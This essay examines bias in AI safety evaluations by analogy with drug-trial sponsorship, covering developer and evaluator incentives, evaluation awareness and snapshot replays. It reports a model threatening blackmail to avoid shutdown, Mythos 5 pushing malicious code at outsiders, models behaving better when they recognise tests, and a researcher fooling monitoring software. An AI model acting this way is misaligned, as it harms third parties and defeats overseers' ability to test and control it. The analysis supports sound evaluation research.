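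ARC Prize's own tests make the innocent explanation more plausible, because they show that scores can drop sharply without a change of tester. ARC Prize measured the prerelease o3 at 76% with limited computing power and 88% with much more, but the released model at 41% on low effort and 53% on medium. This is not a perfect control either, because OpenAI said it had trained the prerelease model on 75% of that benchmark's dataset, and it gave ARC Prize free credits for some of the testing.

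The test setup alone could have been enough. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that a smaller OpenAI model, o3-mini, scored 32% on FrontierMath with OpenAI's tools and 11% with Epoch's setup.

OpenAI's funding does not easily explain the gap between o3's scores of 10% and 25%, because OpenAI had funded the benchmark behind both. If seeing the problems in advance helped OpenAI, it may have raised both scores. The funding still matters to whether either score is a fair measure of o3's mathematical ability.

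To separate the effect of the tester from the effect of the version, OpenAI and Epoch would each have had to test both versions of o3 on the same problems with the same settings. Comparing the two testers' scores on one version would show the effect of the tester, and comparing one tester's scores on the two versions would show the effect of the version. Only two of these four scores are public, OpenAI's for the early version and Epoch's for the later one, so the two effects can't be separated. More trials of o3 by either party under its own conditions would not have helped.

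The funding did clearly affect who could check the scores. Under the agreement, Epoch could test any model it liked but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. This gave OpenAI a say over whether a third party could run the missing tests, and a sponsor can have this kind of control without influencing the scores themselves.

The benchmark has also changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a second version, released in June 2026, that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems by correcting 135 and removing 12. Scores from 2025 and late 2026 therefore come from different tests with the same name, as if psychiatrists had rewritten their depression scale halfway through a comparison of trials.

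Scores have not become steadier since o3. Fortune (2026) compared the results OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra over a day in September. On one benchmark, Astra's score rose from 98.6% in a draft for journalists to 99.99% in the final post. OpenAI's figure for a rival, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, was 87.8% in the early afternoon, 78% three hours later and 83% the next day. OpenAI said that adjustments between draft and final versions were normal. They may well be, but readers saw a different gap between the two models depending on which version they read.

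### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use and to change its behaviour accordingly. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model with this ability and a capacity for deception could look harmless in every evaluation and act differently afterwards. A drug cannot detect that it is in a trial, although patients and staff can bias the results if they know who is receiving it, which is why researchers blind them.

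After the July incident, UK AISI investigated how common such behaviour was. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, built 100 simulated hacking challenges in which a model could attack outsiders unrelated to its task. They ran eight models through these and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and how often it stated in its private reasoning that its tools' responses were fabricated.

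| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

A model's suspicions about a test can distort the results in either direction. If it thinks its surroundings are simulated, it may attack because it expects nobody to be hurt, so the test would overstate how dangerous it is in real use. That could apply to GPT-6 Astra's 32%. The test would understate the danger if the model holds back because it thinks somebody is checking its conduct.

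The second possibility makes the best results in the table harder to interpret. Mythos 5.1 attacked far less often than Mythos 5, and Opus 5.5 never did. But the newer Anthropic models also considered that they might be in a test of their alignment much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. UK AISI cannot say how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests. Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about the explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

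Suppose a model would attack outsiders in 20% of real situations but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 95% of tests. Even an honest, well-funded evaluator with no ties to the developer would see attacks in only 1% of runs (5% × 20%), a twentieth of the real rate.

A model can also score low because an attack seems impractical. When GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did not go through with an attack, the main reason they gave in their reasoning was that they expected obstacles, such as difficulty creating an account. GPT-5.5's score of zero is therefore much less reassuring than it looks, since a more capable successor might get past those obstacles.

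*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) provides more direct evidence that awareness changes behaviour. It reports experiments in which removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduced it. Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, also says that the rate of such awareness rose from 1–2% in one 2025 Anthropic model to 20.6% in experimental models trained with heavy reinforcement learning.

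If models recognise independent and developer-linked tests equally well, both sets of results will be too reassuring, and comparing them will show no bias. If models recognise one kind more easily, perhaps because an evaluator reuses tests that have appeared in a developer's training data, the comparison will show a difference that doesn't come from anyone wanting to please the developer. Research on drug trials offers no way to correct for either problem.

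Models that notice they are being tested also make evaluators more dependent on developers. Apollo argues that evaluators need white-box access, meaning the ability to examine a model's inner workings, to deal with such models. Only the developer can provide that access for an unreleased model.

Evaluators have had some success in making tests hard to recognise. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built a simulated workplace for AI coding agents that the models they tested could not reliably distinguish from real use. That was in April, and later models may be better at telling the two apart. By October, UK AISI had left GPT-6 Astra out of part of its investigation because the model mentioned simulation too often for investigators to trust the results.

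### Repeating a test exactly

AI evaluators can test a preserved snapshot of a model repeatedly without changing it, which gives them a large advantage over drug researchers. Researchers can't run a drug trial twice on the same people, because the first trial changes them, and SURMOUNT-3 took 72 weeks of treatment to produce a single comparison. A model snapshot's answers do vary by chance from run to run, but an evaluator can repeat a question a thousand times and measure that variation directly.

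Running a test can also be cheap. When ARC Prize tested o3 on its harder set of 120 puzzles, a full run cost roughly $150 at low effort ($1.22 per puzzle) and $300 at medium effort ($2.52 per puzzle). ARC Prize published the software it used so that others could repeat the runs on its public puzzles.

Models on long tasks periodically condense their work into a summary and continue from that. In UK AISI's investigation, Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue, with simulated responses in place of the internet. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run they observed, even with all 16 pieces added. When they also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it attacked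 in 3 of 25 runs.

UK AISI's researchers could also question the model at the same point. It often said the attack would harm a real person in situations where it attacked when left to continue. Medical researchers cannot return a patient to the morning before a heart attack, change one fact and watch again. UK AISI has stronger evidence than most trials could provide on the narrow question of what caused this behaviour.

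The replays rely on the model believing that the simulated responses are real. And a thousand runs by one evaluator are still one evaluation. They show how the model behaves under that evaluator's conditions, but not whether an evaluator with ties to the developer would have chosen different conditions or described the results more favorably.

To find that out, evaluators with and without ties would have to assess the same snapshot. This would be the AI version of Oostrom's matched pairs, and it could need fewer evaluations than the 207 per group calculated above. If the two evaluators disagreed only where the developer's influence turned an unfavourable verdict into a favourable one, about 56 pairs would be enough to detect a rise in favourable verdicts from 50% to 63.5%. If their verdicts on the same snapshot were no more alike than verdicts on different ones, a little over 200 pairs would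 be needed. The true figure is probably between these two.

Either number is possible only if someone keeps the snapshot. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that existing guidelines for medical trials assume the treatment stays the same, and advises researchers who study how AI affects people's work to fix the model version for the length of the study. A company can do this more easily than its critics can. McCaslin and colleagues note that even a very detailed report may not let outsiders repeat a test that used a private version of a model. If a developer retires a snapshot or denies a second evaluator access to it, the exact test can't be repeated. Anyone can keep a copy of a model whose weights are public, such as those from DeepSeek and Qwen, and test the identical file years later.

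## What developers gain from reassuring and from alarming results

Even with a registry and preserved snapshots, outsiders looking for sponsorship bias would need to know which result the developer wanted. The transfer argument's fourth premise is that there is only one such result, as there usually is when a company tests its own drug against a placebo. This premise is often false for AI developers, because the abilities that make a model dangerous are often the ones customers pay for. A developer's direction of interest, meaning the result it would gain from, can therefore be reassuring for one assessment and alarming for the next.

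### What each kind of result is worth

A reassuring result lets a developer sell its model to everyone and spend less on safeguards. Safeguards also annoy customers, as Anthropic found when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 passes some requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's Dianne Penn said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch. Silicon Canals reported that the filters were soon sending routine questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines and cancer to the weaker model. If tests had shown that Fable 5 was no more useful to a weapon maker than Opus 4.8, Anthropic could have done without the biology filters.

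Reassurance also helps a developer with lawmakers and courts. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that an industry facing regulation gains by denying risks and delaying action, as tobacco and fossil fuel companies did. They also cite Bing Chat, Microsoft's AI search assistant, which threatened some users after its launch in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, although other developers could have learned from one.

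Alarming results can be worth money too. A model that finds security flaws nobody else has noticed is dangerous for the same reason that it is valuable, so a frightening test score is also evidence of ability. It can interest investors and governments. It can also strengthen the case for rules that cost rivals more than they cost the developer, and the case against open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Hiscott (2025) compares AI companies with tobacco companies in *Smokescreen*, but notes that some AI leaders stress the dangers of their own products. A cynical explanation, Hiscott writes, is that they want regulators to see them as the only people who can solve the problem.

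Even legal liability can push a company towards alarm, since a company that has warned its investors about a risk is harder to sue for hiding it. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted about 69,800 words in the filing's section on risks, against 15,600 in Meta's. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing plays the danger down "quite a lot" so that Anthropic sounds like a normal company. If informed readers can't agree on which way a company tilted its own filing, they will struggle to predict which way it would tilt someone else's evaluation.

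### The four kinds of assessment

The table lists a developer's likely interests in each of the four kinds of assessment that outside evaluators carry out. The entries are judgments about incentives, and nobody has measured how strongly developers act on them.

| Assessment | What a reassuring result brings | What an alarming result brings | Likely direction of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Wider release, fewer safeguards | Proof of ability, attention from governments and investors | Mixed, and different for each ability |
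| Tendency to misbehave | Customers' trust | Credit for candour, support for regulation | Mostly reassuring |
| Safeguards | Permission to release a powerful model | A chance to fix holes, if the result stays private | Reassuring in public |
| Overall risk | Freedom to continue | Influence over policy | Reassuring about its own models, sometimes alarming about the industry |

The result a developer would prefer is hardest to predict for capability tests. A developer has little to gain from a finding that its model helps people make nerve agents, because no legitimate customer wants that. But banks and governments will pay for a model that finds their security weaknesses before criminals do. Skill at software and research sells best of all, though a high enough score can trigger a developer's own safety commitments. It was therefore unclear whether OpenAI would have preferred METR to report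 a time horizon of 11 hours or 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Developers have a clearer commercial interest in results about a model's tendency to misbehave. Customers don't want to buy a coding agent that might sabotage their work. *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in a Fortune interview that "businesses value trust and reliability." A developer can still win some credit by publishing its model's bad behaviour, but a competitor can use the same finding in a sales pitch.

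Developers want testers to find weaknesses in their safeguards while the findings are private and there is time to fix them. Once a model is on sale, they want the public to hear that the safeguards work. A developer may therefore prefer alarming results in an evaluator's private report and reassuring results in the published one, even though both cover the same tests.

Overall risk judgments depend on whose risk is being judged. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that AI capable of building its own successors might increase the risk of humans losing control. A writer for the Council on Foreign Relations thought Anthropic was right to issue the warning but had understated the risks. Anthropic's risk reports rate the danger from its current models as low. Anthropic's two positions are consistent, and each suits the company, because the warning supports regulation of the whole industry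 and the low rating allows the company to keep working.

A reassuring result can also be unflattering to the developer. When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's case on misalignment in October, they agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. A developer would much rather hear that its model is capable and aligned.

Many developers probably gain most when the same model gets an alarming result on a capability test and a reassuring one on a safeguard test, because it then looks both powerful and safe to buy. Fable 5 came close to this. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricts to vetted partners, but its filters allowed the company to sell it to everyone. A reader who assumed that every developer-linked result understates the danger would correct the safeguard result in the right direction but the capability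 result in the wrong one.

### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's statements about its research speed in 2026 are the clearest case of a developer leaning towards reassurance. Its safety policy sets a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the two conditions for meeting it. Anthropic must observe or expect that its models' capabilities are improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and AI, rather than extra computing power or other inputs, must be a plausible cause.

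In August, Anthropic told the public that the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of two, while its private central estimate was just below two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private text also included the words "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

If the central estimate was 1.95 with a standard error of 0.3, which is modest given how hard research speed is to measure, the chance that the true factor was above two would be about 43%. It would be somewhat lower if the estimate was more likely too high than too low, as Anthropic believed. A reader of "not yet by a factor of 2" would probably not guess that Anthropic saw a substantial chance that the factor was already above two.

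METR also rated the risk as low, so the wording did not hide a danger METR thought was high. Anthropic wrote in its later filing for investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who had no part in METR's assessment and did not see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, said AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say by how much.

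The investors' filing and the risk report had different readers, which may explain some of the difference in tone. Mowshowitz describes AI that improves itself as the core of the business plan in the filing, so investors have a reason to welcome a fast speed-up. The risk report assesses whether the speed-up is dangerous. But AI progress at Anthropic was also accelerating, so "imminently" may have been more accurate in the autumn than in the summer.

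Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, had a smaller problem of the same kind. In it, Anthropic argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, based partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a negative one. This probably made the case for low risk look slightly stronger, though a single miscount could easily be a mistake. METR also thought the sample was too small and that similar surveys had proved hard to interpret. It would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

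Developers can also affect whether a result is reassuring by moving the threshold. The contents list of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A developer may have good reason to update a threshold, such as finding that the old one measured the wrong thing. But a developer that sets its own thresholds can also change them when a result comes in close to the line, which a drug company can't do with the standard for approval.

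The same August report also contains strong evidence that Anthropic does not always lean towards reassurance. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes its disclosure that filters against bioweapon requests had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. Anthropic also revised its February verdict for the worse. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that the company raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", and that its best tests of research ability had become too easy to be informative.

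Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of these reports, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had revealed alarming information it did not have to disclose, though he made this conditional on the company not silently omitting the worst of it. Readers can't check that condition, but a company that only wanted to look safe would have left out the mistake with the filters. Anthropic might still have played down the speed-up, because admitting a mistake that is already fixed does a company much less harm than admitting it has crossed a threshold that may require action.

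### Models too dangerous to release

Developers have also held models back and given danger as the reason. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs, but published only a small version, saying it feared that people would use the full one for fake news, impersonation and spam. Critics accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then researchers from Brown University had built and published their own copy. The fear looks excessive in hindsight, though this doesn't show that it was insincere.

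In April 2026 Anthropic similarly offered a far more capable model, Claude Mythos, only to a limited number of partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Oninvest, Anthropic said that Mythos had found thousands of unknown flaws in operating systems and web browsers, some 27 years old. The plan was to fix the flaws before others could find them. Amodei expected open-weight and Chinese developers to match the model within six to twelve months.

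Sam Altman called Anthropic's messaging about Claude Mythos "clearly incredible marketing". Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) quotes him comparing Anthropic to a company that has built a bomb and offers to sell you a shelter for $100 million. Altman runs OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, which had itself withheld GPT-2.

In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the AI critic Gary Marcus notes that Anthropic's valuation jumped after it called the model too dangerous to release, and that two months later it added some guardrails and sold the model to anyone who could pay. The Mythos models without those guardrails remained available only to vetted partners, so Anthropic did not simply drop its objection. Two months may also have been enough to build the filters and give defenders a head start. The rise in valuation is hard to interpret,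 because investors would have paid more for a model with these abilities whether or not Anthropic had called it dangerous. Isolating the effect of the warning would require a comparable model whose developer gave no warning.

A claim can be both true and good for business, and an alarming result is biased only if it goes further than the evidence supports. David Sacks, an investor who advised President Trump on AI, has often accused Anthropic of scaremongering, but Entrepreneur Loop's *Is Anthropic's "Too Dangerous to Release" Claim Just Brilliant AI Safety Marketing* quotes him as saying that the company's hacking claims were "more on the legitimate side".

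Sacks complained more strongly about an earlier result. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that some versions of its Opus model had threatened blackmail to avoid being shut down, for instance by threatening to reveal an engineer's affair. Sacks said the company had prompted the model more than 200 times to get what it wanted and had "reverse engineered" the result for headlines.

Running a test 200 times is a reasonable way to look for rare behaviour, but readers need to know about all 200. If a model had a 1% chance of attempting blackmail in any one scenario, a researcher who tried 200 scenarios would have about an 87% chance of seeing at least one attempt. Publishing only the scenario that produced blackmail would be selective reporting, like a drug company publishing only its successful trials, except that it would make the model look worse rather than better. Whether Sacks's complaint is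 fair depends on how Anthropic searched for the scenario and what it told readers about the search. Sacks gave no evidence that Anthropic had hidden the scenarios that produced no blackmail.

The danger claims about GPT-2 and Mythos came from the developers themselves, as did the public wording on research speed. They are good evidence of what developers want, but weak evidence that outside evaluators' findings lean the same way. A developer that wanted an alarming finding could get one without pressuring the evaluator, by supplying better tools, plenty of time and a version of the model without safeguards. A developer that wanted a reassuring finding could do the opposite. Evaluators need generous access to find real dangers, so such access is not itself a sign of bias.

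### Rules that burden rivals

People who accuse developers of exaggerating danger often say the motive is regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to benefit the companies those rules are meant to control. In November 2025 Anthropic said it had stopped a large cyberattack carried out mostly by AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator worried by the news that he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture". According to Rogelberg, LeCun thought the aim was to regulate open-source models out of existence. Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the industry, made a similar charge against Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in a statement to Fortune (2025).

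In an essay in June, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and for governments to block or reverse the release of models that fail. Axios covered the essay in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance or of using frightening scenarios as a marketing ploy.

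Alarming results could help large developers if they lead to rules that burden competitors more. If testing cost every developer $10 million a year, a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.02% of it on compliance, while one with $100 million would spend 10%. Rules requiring developers to withdraw released models would be especially hard on open-weight developers, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

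Amodei answered the charge in August by arguing that Anthropic has supported policies that slow down the leading companies and give smaller rivals an advantage (Ma, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*). He said the right rules could constrain the power of those companies and leave room for open-weight models. He also denied being too gloomy, and argued that being honest about risks harms public trust no more than ignoring them does.

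The state laws give him some support. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put their main duties on large developers, so Anthropic bears the cost and most small companies don't. That is hard to reconcile with a simple plan to crush start-ups, but it doesn't resolve the worry about open weights, since some of the strongest open-weight models come from large companies. The people making the accusation also have interests. LeCun's employer had given away its models' weights, and Nvidia sells more chips when more companies build AI.

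Developers disagree about regulation, so they may gain from different results. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that favours AI safety rules and opposes groups backed by OpenAI's investors. Suppose an evaluator found that all the leading models could help a novice make a pathogen. A developer that wanted strict rules could cite the finding in Congress, while one that opposed them would prefer that it had not been published. A developer's involvement in an evaluation is therefore not enough to predict the direction of bias, even for a single kind of test.

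### Drug makers profit from alarm too

A defender of the transfer argument could reply that drug companies have mixed interests too. A company that sells a treatment gains when people worry more about the disease, and the medical writer Lynn Payer popularised the term "disease-mongering" for this in the 1990s. A company also gains when a trial makes a competitor's drug look bad, which is why the rival-funded statin trials so often had results unfavourable to the newer drug.

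Drug makers can even gain from alarm about their own products. In 2010 Purdue Pharma replaced its opioid painkiller OxyContin with a version that was harder to crush and inject. In 2013 the FDA decided that the original version's risk of abuse outweighed its benefits and refused to approve generic copies of it, which protected the new version from cheaper competition.

Drugs and AI therefore differ in degree, but the difference matters a great deal for measurement. In medicine, the alarming results that help a company usually concern something other than the product it is selling, such as the disease, a rival's drug or an obsolete version. A researcher can generally use the names of the funder and the drug to work out who gains, without reading the results. Bero and colleagues did this for statins.

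Drug trials also usually measure benefits and harms separately. In a trial of tirzepatide, for example, Lilly would like patients to lose more weight and fewer of them to feel sick. A test of how well an AI model finds security flaws produces one score that reflects both the benefit and the harm. To predict whether a developer would want a high or low score, a researcher would need to know which ability was tested, the developer's position on regulation, how close the model was to a safety threshold, and perhaps whether the company was about to sell shares.

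### When opposite biases cancel

Mixed interests also make average figures misleading. Suppose that developer involvement shifts every evaluation by the same amount, d, on some scale of how safe the model looks. In a share q of evaluations the shift is towards reassurance, and in the rest it is towards alarm. The average bias is then:

average bias = q × d + (1 − q) × (−d) = (2q − 1)d

Here q is the share of developers that want reassuring results, and d is the size of the error in each result, which leans toward what its developer wants. If every developer wants reassurance, q is 1 and the average bias is d, as the transfer argument assumes. If half of them want alarm, q is 0.5 and the average bias is zero, although every result is still wrong by d.

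If a reader applies the same discount to every evaluation, the best discount is the average bias. The remaining errors have a typical size (root mean square) of 2d√(q(1 − q)).

| Share tilted towards reassurance (q) | Average bias | Typical error after subtracting it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | d | 0 |
| 90% | 0.8d | 0.6d |
| 75% | 0.5d | 0.87d |
| 50% | 0 | d |

Even if nine in ten developers want reassurance, a uniform discount removes only 40% of the typical error. Applying the full discount from drug trials can be worse than making no correction. If only half of developers want reassurance (q = 0.5), subtracting the full discount d from every result would correct half of the results exactly and leave the other half wrong by 2d, raising the typical error from d to about 1.4d.

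The shifts need not be equal in size to cancel out. If three-quarters of evaluations leaned towards reassurance by 2 points and the rest leaned towards alarm by 6, the average bias would again be zero.

A study that compares developer-linked evaluations with independent ones could find no average difference even if the bias is large, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose that independent results have a standard deviation of 10 points and developer involvement shifts each result by 5 points. If all the shifts run the same way, about 63 evaluations in each group give an 80% chance of detecting the bias. If half run each way, adding more evaluations will not reveal a difference in the averages. The developer-linked results would be more spread out, with a standard deviation of 11.2 instead of 10, but detecting that would take about 630 evaluations in each group.

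A researcher can avoid the problem by predicting, before seeing the results, which result each developer would want from each evaluation, and then measuring shifts in that direction. About 63 evaluations in each group would then be enough again, if the predictions were right. If a quarter were wrong, the measured shift would be half the true one, and the study would need about four times as many evaluations.

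## What evaluators gain from alarming and from reassuring results

The fourth premise concerns who has an interest in the result. In a drug trial, this is usually the company. A contract research organisation that runs the trial for a fee has little reason to care whether the drug works, except to please its client. Many AI safety evaluators, however, took up the work because they think AI could cause a catastrophe, and their reputation and funding depend partly on what they find. Their interests could add to the developer's influence on a result or work against it.

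### Why alarm can pay

Anton Leicht's essay *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written when OpenAI's o1 was new, argues that evaluators face pressure to look for dramatic abilities. Journalists, company founders and social media users pay attention to frightening results. Developers can benefit too, because a dangerous model seems capable. Leicht thinks a headline about misbehaviour is almost as good when the model misbehaves in 1% of runs as in 50%, so evaluators get little credit for measuring the rate carefully.

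An evaluator who emphasizes whatever draws attention can overstate a danger without reporting anything false. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of runs in each of 20 scenarios, and the evaluator runs each scenario 100 times. There is about an 81% chance that at least one scenario will produce three or more cases, at least triple the true rate. If the evaluator leads with that scenario, most readers will remember the inflated figure.

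Financial incentives could have the same effect. The donors who pay for evaluations often also fund policy groups that want governments to require them, and Leicht points out that these groups are in effect campaigning for their sister organisations' income. Selling evaluations creates a similar problem. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, helped draft SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, while involved with Gray Swan, a company that sells evaluations. Leicht says Hendrycks eventually resolved the conflict, but it probably reduced political support for the bill.

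It is harder to show that donors reward alarming findings. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. During that time it published two reviews in which it agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, and it concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. Donors may still have been responding to METR's measurements of how fast models are improving, which many people find alarming, but they evidently did not need every report to reach an alarming conclusion.

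METR also tells its supporters about reassuring findings, which an organisation that wanted only to frighten donors could leave out. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how one of its researchers worked inside Anthropic for weeks, playing a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. The report adds that monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so current models would find it very hard to do the same.

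### The attack on effective altruism

In September 2026 officials in the Trump administration made the evaluators' motives a political issue by attacking effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has directed a lot of money to reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reported that the movement had become a target of top administration figures. According to Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, they attacked it for promoting AI "doom", and their critics called this a distraction from growing public concern. David Sacks had already spoken of a "doomer industrial complex", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

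Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics had singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism and to AI companies. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, is married to one of the outsiders who led the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small, and that people from the leading companies are well suited to evaluating models.

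An evaluator whose friends and donors believe AI may kill everyone might exaggerate the danger, while one with a spouse or former colleagues at a developer might play it down. If an evaluator has both kinds of ties, the biases could partly cancel out, and knowing about the ties isn't enough to predict whether the evaluator will overstate or understate the danger. An accusation of bias may still be correct, but it doesn't tell readers which way to adjust the findings.

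Some of the attacks have little to do with measurement. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), from the campaign group Foundation for Freedom Online, likens AI safety experts to the researchers who worked on online disinformation. It objects that METR's chief executive has supported open borders and that METR works with RAND, a research organisation that gets more than half its funding from the federal government. Neither fact is a reason to expect METR to overestimate or underestimate a model's abilities.

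### How reassurance can pay

Other critics accuse evaluators of making the companies look safer than they are. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) responds to an essay in which Dario Amodei proposed embedding evaluators such as METR in AI companies and compared them to bank supervisors. Gyges thinks METR lacks the staff and independence to check Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

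The objections about staff and authority concern METR's power, and an evaluator with little power can still report accurately. The social ties are more relevant to bias, because an evaluator who expects to socialize with the people responsible for a safety system may describe its failures more gently.

Campaigners for a ban on superintelligent AI think developers should have to prove that their work won't cause a catastrophe before they continue. Evaluators instead look for evidence of danger in one model at a time, so development continues unless somebody finds some. The campaigners also say that evaluators have drawn money and talent away from the push for binding laws, and have given companies free testing and good publicity.

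Defenders reply that lawmakers find it easier to require tests that already exist. Drug regulation in the United States also grew in steps. In 1938 Congress began requiring companies to show the FDA that new drugs were safe, but it didn't require them to show that the drugs worked until 1962.

The campaigners could be right about the burden of proof even if every individual evaluation were accurate. The problem they describe lies in what people conclude when a test finds nothing, so comparing evaluations with each other would not reveal it. But the campaigners do identify an interest that evaluators share. Evaluators would have nothing left to test if governments banned the most advanced models, and nobody would pay for testing if everybody agreed the models were harmless. Evaluators as a group probably do best when results are worrying enough to justify more evaluations but not so worrying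 that development stops. This is a claim about incentives, and an evaluator sincerely afraid of AI would presumably accept losing a job to avoid a catastrophe.

Leicht thinks evaluators lose credibility when they publish dramatic results about models that are then released without restrictions. If the results show serious danger now, evaluators should be calling for developers to stop. If the results only show where the technology is heading, as Leicht believes, they are presented too dramatically, and sceptics will be able to say that evaluators worried about an earlier model that did no harm. He suggests that evaluations should lead to plain recommendations, ranging from "don't release this at all" to "release this with no limitations", so that outsiders can later judge whether evaluators raised false alarms. Evaluators would find this uncomfortable because it would expose both their false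 alarms and the dangers they missed.

### Researcher allegiance and white hat bias

Medicine and psychology have evidence on researchers who care about the answer without being paid to reach it. Psychologists who test talking therapies often favour one of them, perhaps because they invented it or trained in it, a preference called researcher allegiance. *The Researcher's Own Therapy Allegiances* (Luborsky, Diguer and colleagues, 1999) examined 29 comparisons of therapies and found a correlation of 0.85 between allegiance and results, meaning that allegiance could statistically account for about 72% of the variation in which therapy came out ahead.

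That figure was too high to be typical. Munder, Brütsch and colleagues (2013), in *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research*, combined 30 meta-analyses and found an average correlation of about 0.26, which accounts for about 7% of the variation. They convert it to a standardised difference of 0.54, conventionally a moderate effect. This isn't directly comparable with Oostrom's estimate of 0.17 for drug sponsorship, because it is relative to how much the results of therapy trials vary, while Oostrom's is relative to how much patients' symptoms vary.

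As with statins, bias may not explain all of the link between researchers' allegiance and their results, because researchers may come to favour a therapy after seeing that it works. Munder, Flückiger and colleagues (2012) tested this explanation by looking only at trials that compared different versions of trauma-focused therapy, which work about equally well. Allegiance still predicted the results and accounted for about 12% of the variation.

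This research fits evaluators better than the drug evidence does in one respect, because the preference belongs to the people who design and run the test. A researcher who expects a therapy to work may deliver it more skilfully than its rival, and an evaluator who expects a model to be dangerous may spend longer finding instructions that bring out dangerous behaviour. Extra effort on one therapy makes a trial's comparison unfair, but an evaluator estimating the worst a model could do is supposed to try as hard as possible. The result becomes biased only if the evaluator presents it as the model's usual behaviour, or tries harder with one developer's model than another's.

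Nobody has calculated an allegiance effect for AI evaluations. A researcher would have to rate each evaluator's beliefs before the test and compare evaluators whose beliefs differ, but people who think AI risk is overblown seldom run these evaluations.

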